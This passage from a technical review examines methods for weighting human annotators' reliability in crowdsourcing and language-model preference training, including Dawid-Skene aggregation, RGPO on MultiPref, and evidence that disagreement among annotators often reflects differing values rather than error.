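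A researcher could study cold start without new annotators by replaying a dataset with known answers one question at a time, estimating trust only from earlier answers, and plotting decision accuracy against the question number. Wullschleger and colleagues instead fit their models to pooled data, so their results describe what the methods can do after cold start.

### Graded answers contain more to work with

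Guo and colleagues ask their trainers only for a yes or a no. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) compares how much a better aggregation method can help with yes-or-no answers and with answers on a finer scale. Thirty-nine crowdworkers from Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics with older relatives. Each answer was a number from −5 to +5.

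Kagrecha and colleagues tested methods for predicting how opinion is spread across a population. They gave each method the answers of up to 18 people from one group and compared its prediction with the answers of 19 other people. The simple method, regularised averaging, blends the share of people who gave each score with the usual pattern over all questions. The alternative, a small neural network, learns from other questions how particular people's answers relate to the opinions of the second group. The researchers also converted the same answers to coarser scales of five points and two points.

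| Scale | Saving in people with the neural network |
|---|---|
| 2 points | Almost none (about 17 people match an average of 18) |
| 5 points | 44% (about 10 match an average of 18) |
| 11 points | 54% |

This happens because averaging discards information. To estimate how many people would give a score of 2 or lower, it uses only whether each person's score was 2 or lower. So a −5 and a +1 count the same, even though a −5 from someone who usually scores generously suggests that others will dislike the idea too. Yes-or-no answers don't contain this extra information.

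The yes-or-no result is consistent with the results from the crowdsourced datasets. Although the network could learn a different weight for each person from roughly 800 training questions, it reduced the number of people needed by only about one in eighteen. This is weak evidence about trust because the questions concerned people's own comfort, and no one's answer to such a question is more accurate than another's. It suggests that learned weights are of little use when people differ in opinion but not in skill. That finding doesn't apply to a group containing Ana and several people who guess, because its members differ in skill.

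Language-model developers often ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response, then record only "better", "worse" or "equal". Kagrecha and colleagues describe several well-known projects that did this and then trained a reward model in a way that amounts to averaging. With measures of error closer to that use, the neural network still needed 29% fewer people on the five-point scale and 36% fewer on the eleven-point scale.

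Training the network takes extra scores before it saves any. In an example by Kagrecha and colleagues, averaging uses 20 scores per question, whereas the network needs 14 once it has trained on 1,000 questions with 20 extra scores each. For 10,000 questions, this reduces the total from 200,000 scores to 160,000. The network makes up for the 20,000 training scores only after about 3,300 questions, so averaging needs fewer scores on smaller projects. The experiment varies the number of people per question but keeps the training set large, so it doesn't show how either method performs on the first hundred questions.

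### Estimated reliability in language-model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Bayesian aggregation on real feedback for a learning system. Its main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Each comparison has four annotations, from a pool of 227 people that includes ordinary annotators and domain experts. The baseline, called a uniform ensemble, counts every annotator equally.

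Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) works in two stages. It first fits a Dawid-Skene model with three possible answers, "A is better", "B is better" and "tie", and picks the most probable one for each comparison. An annotator's trust is the average of three success rates, one for each possible right answer. RGPO then sets how strongly the language model learns from each comparison, based on how evenly the annotators' total trust is split between A and B.

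RGPO therefore uses Bayesian aggregation to choose the label and a trust-weighted vote share to set how strongly the model learns from it. Under the formula as printed, a comparison with a unanimous vote gets a training weight of 0.88, a three-to-one vote among equally trusted annotators gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50. Like any vote share, the weight doesn't depend on the overall level of trust, so four weak annotators who agree produce the same weight as four experts who agree.

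Huang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO, SimPO and IPO. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and the other two are variants of it. For MultiPref, the table shows how often the trained model's response beat an older GPT-4 model's on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

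| Algorithm | Llama, equal votes | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, equal votes | Qwen, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% |

Across both datasets and all measures, RGPO scored higher in 32 of 36 comparisons. Only 15 of those gains were statistically significant, and 10 of the 15 were with SimPO. Some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had failed. On the second dataset, HelpSteer2, SimPO with equal votes reduced Llama's win rate on another benchmark from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back only to 25.6%.

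The version that keeps the Dawid-Skene labels but drops the training weights gives the most informative comparison of aggregation rules. With Llama and DPO, it scored 45.4% on Arena-Hard, 1.7 points above equal votes. The full method added another 1.2 points.

Even those 1.7 points may come from dropping contested comparisons rather than from knowing whom to trust. The Dawid-Skene model labelled 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for equal votes, and Huang and colleagues removed all ties before training, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 pairs and the baseline on about 9,200. They report that RGPO also cuts training time by 19% and credit this partly to reduced noise, but 19% fewer pairs would explain it. As a check, they removed annotations with low self-reported confidence, which raised the baseline to 45.2%. But this affected only 4% of annotations, so it isn't a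 matched test. A better test would drop the most evenly split comparisons from the equal-vote training set until it was the same size as RGPO's.

The HelpSteer2 results are another reason for doubt. The dataset doesn't record who gave which answer, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator. They found systematic differences between the six positions and take the gains on this dataset as a sign that the stand-ins work. But if a method for identifying reliable annotators also helps when the annotators are unknown, some of the benefit probably comes from something other than identifying them.

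Cold start also affects trust estimates within a pooled dataset. Most MultiPref annotators got a trust between 0.5 and 0.8, with a tail below 0.4. Huang and colleagues traced this tail mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons. The update formula explains at least part of it. If someone labels a single comparison and chooses A, the formula estimates that they always choose A, whatever the right answer is. Their estimated success rate is 1 when A is right and 0 in the other two cases, so their trust is exactly one third, whether their answer was right or wrong.

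In the Dawid-Skene model, a person who always says A provides no evidence, so a newcomer's only vote has no effect on the label, though it still gets about half the weight of a typical vote in training. Someone who never says "tie" can't get a trust score above two thirds, however good their other answers are. A prior on the success rates would reduce both effects.

### One annotator per comparison

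Huang and colleagues note that very few public preference datasets have several annotations per comparison. Methods based on agreement between annotators can't be used when there is only one. If A and B are equally likely to be the better response, an expert picks A half of the time, and so does someone who guesses, so their votes look the same. Grading people against the majority answer doesn't help, since each answer would be compared only with itself.

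A reward model can connect annotators indirectly, because it learns from all of them and can predict how each should answer. Liu and colleagues describe models with the same preference formula as Hosseini and colleagues, in which a number β for each annotator measures how closely their choices follow the reward. If the rewards of two responses differ by 1, an annotator with β = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, one with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 0 guesses.

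The votes determine only the product of β and the reward difference. Doubling every β and halving every reward changes no prediction, so the system can at best rank people by reliability. Even this ranking depends on the reward model being right. The reward model has learned from the same answers, so people who supplied many of them will tend to look reliable, and someone with unusual preferences will look careless. Liu and colleagues add that a single β per person ignores differences between topics. They leave open when such parameters can be recovered at all from sparse and conflicting comparisons.

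A designer can avoid much of this by giving everyone a few questions in common. Having all 227 MultiPref annotators answer the same 20 comparisons would have taken 4,540 annotations, or 11% of the total. The combined answers would almost certainly be correct if the crowd is better than chance. Each person's estimated accuracy would still have a standard error of about 0.1, so the estimates could raise doubts about someone who guesses but could not rank the competent annotators.

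### Disagreement that isn't error

Both rules assume that each question has one right answer. When annotators have different preferences, giving any of them a low trust value is itself a mistake.

Suppose ten annotators rate an assistant's replies. Seven prefer blunt replies, three prefer gentle ones, and all ten report their preferences faithfully. The two preferences conflict on half of the questions and coincide on the rest. If the system grades annotators against the majority, trust approaches 1 for the seven and 0.5 for the three. On a disputed question, trust-weighted voting reduces the minority's share from 30% to 18%, while Bayesian aggregation gives the minority no weight. If the preferences conflict on 80% of the questions, the minority's trust falls to 0.2, and Bayesian aggregation counts their votes for gentle replies as evidence for blunt ones.

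The majority would have won these votes anyway, but the minority's low trust also reduces their influence on questions of fact, where they may be as accurate as anyone else. Trust-weighted voting limits this harm because everyone keeps a positive weight, which is an advantage over Bayesian aggregation here. It doesn't fix the underlying problem that one number represents both skill and taste.

Expertise doesn't remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health prompts, using shared instructions and a calibrated scoring guide. Agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings have nothing in common, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists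 disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, the topics where errors are most serious.

The differences were also systematic, with average gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different clinical outlooks. One put safety first, another keeping the patient engaged, and a third cultural context. Averaging their ratings produces a score that may match nobody's idea of good care. A Dawid-Skene model would probably give more weight to whichever two agreed more often and treat the other as less reliable. Three people are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, but their ratings do show that shared training doesn't guarantee agreement.

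An annotator may also have no settled view. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many answers collected for training language models don't reflect genuine preferences. They searched two datasets for pairs of ratings that one person had given to nearly the same thing on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot conversations, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 36% did, though the paired prompts were less alike. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

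When an annotator has no opinion, their answer is a guess, and a trust of 0.5 would describe it well. But whether they have an opinion depends on the question as much as on the person, so a single trust value per person can't capture it. Someone with no view on a greeting may have a firm view on instructions for sabotaging a reactor.

Basing trust on consistency instead of agreement wouldn't penalise a minority with stable views, but the results for PluriHarms show that this choice isn't neutral either. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether reward models trained on the new labels would be better. Measuring consistency also can't detect a stable misunderstanding, such as when an annotator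 always takes "helpful" to mean "long".

### Where one right answer is a fair assumption

The objection is much weaker for judgements of fact or skill. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept the usual approach when three conditions hold: annotators understand the question the same way, their views are stable, and the form of the question doesn't distort the answer. Disagreement is then mostly random error, and combining answers recovers the signal. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions.

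Someone could check whether two listings describe the same camera. Guo and colleagues asked their trainers whether a move was the best one available, which can also be checked if the goal and the penalties are fixed. A trainer who repeatedly approves steps towards the cliff is making mistakes, so it is fair to trust them less.

One preference dataset can contain both kinds of question. In examples that Huang and colleagues give from MultiPref, all four annotators preferred the same explanation of a Sierpinski triangle, a well-defined geometric figure, but they disagreed about two lists of ways to keep food warm. RGPO gives the second kind less weight in training, which seems sensible if the votes are noise. If they reflect different needs, the language model learns less about the cases where it should perhaps ask the user. Separate trust values for the two kinds of question would at least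 stop an annotator's differences in taste from lowering the trust placed in their answers about geometry.

With four or more annotators, we can use the votes to partly test whether there is one right answer and people err independently. If both are true, any two annotators' rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement is, as before, a product of one number for each person. Multiplying this difference for Ana and Ben by the one for Cleo and a fourth annotator, Dan, should therefore give the same result as multiplying the difference for Ana and Cleo by the one for Ben and Dan. Now suppose that Ana and Ben always agree, Cleo and Dan always agree, and the two pairs disagree with each other on half of the questions. The first product is 1 and the second is 0, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. A gap this large can show up after a few dozen shared questions, but it doesn't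 show whether people who agree share a value or learned the same mistake. Somebody has to ask them, as Jafari and colleagues did.
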